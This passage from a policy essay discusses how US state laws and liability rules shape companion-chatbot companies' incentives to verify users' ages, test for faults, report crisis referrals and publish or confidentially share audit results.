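Some current rules reward companies for knowing less about their users. Several duties in SB 243 apply only if a company "knows" that a user is a minor, and the law firm ZwillGen raises the question of when a company knows this. A company that never asks users' ages can more easily argue that it didn't know than one that does ask. Oregon's law reduces this advantage by also covering companies with "reason to believe" that a user is a minor. According to the California Legislature, SB 1119 removes the duties that depend on knowledge, and a separate law requires apps to request a user's age bracket from an operating system or app store.

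California, Oregon and Washington will also require companies to report how often they refer users to crisis services. A low number could mean that few users were in danger, or that the company's system missed them. If journalists treat high numbers as a scandal, companies will have a reason to use worse detectors.

An invented example illustrates the incentives. A company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new companion chatbot has a fault that will do $10 million of harm. A $500,000 test will find the fault if it exists, and fixing it would cost $3 million.

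If the company has to pay for all the harm, skipping the test costs it $2 million on average (20% of $10 million). Testing and fixing costs $1.1 million on average ($500,000 plus 20% of $3 million), so the company tests. But if only a fifth of the harm leads to payments, skipping the test costs $400,000 on average, less than testing and fixing, so the company doesn't test.

A duty to test isn't enough by itself, because a company that finds the fault would pay $2 million in compensation if it left the fault in place and $3 million to fix it. But a jury could treat the ignored test result as conscious disregard and double the awards, as in *K.G.M.*, and the company would then fix the fault because leaving it would cost $4 million. The expected penalty for skipping the test would also have to be above $700,000, or the company would save money by not testing. Lawmakers can also require companies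 to deal with the risks they find, as the June version of SB 1119 did.

According to the same committee analysis, the American Innovators Network complained that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. This is a fair worry about trials with users, which may need tens of thousands of people per version. Running a few thousand simulated conversations is much cheaper. Lawmakers could require these behavioural tests of every companion, and long trials only of companies with enough users to run them.

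Companies also fear that publishing bad results will get them sued, which gives them a reason to choose easy tests. Some proposals would give developers limited protection from lawsuits. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would shield AI developers from some suits over professionals' use of their products if they publish documents describing how their models work and how the models are meant to behave. The protection wouldn't cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against some injury claims if they had a certificate from an approved private body.

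Full immunity would be too generous to companion chatbot companies, because a company could pass a weak test, publish the score and leave injured users to bear the cost. It makes more sense to protect a company from punitive damages if it used tests that a regulator chose, published every result and fixed the problems it found. Injured users could still claim compensation. They would give up little, because punitive damages are meant to punish conscious disregard of risk, and such a company has shown little of that.

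Regulators can also get results that companies don't publish. *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has ordered Google, Character.AI, Meta, Snapchat and OpenAI to provide detailed information about their companion products, including how they make money from engagement. Under the June text of SB 1119, companies would give their audit reports to California's attorney general in confidence, and approved researchers could study anonymised totals. Confidentiality would make companies less nervous about looking for problems, but parents choosing a chatbot for their child wouldn't see the individual reports. Publishing the main behavioural scores while keeping the detailed audits confidential would let parents compare chatbots.
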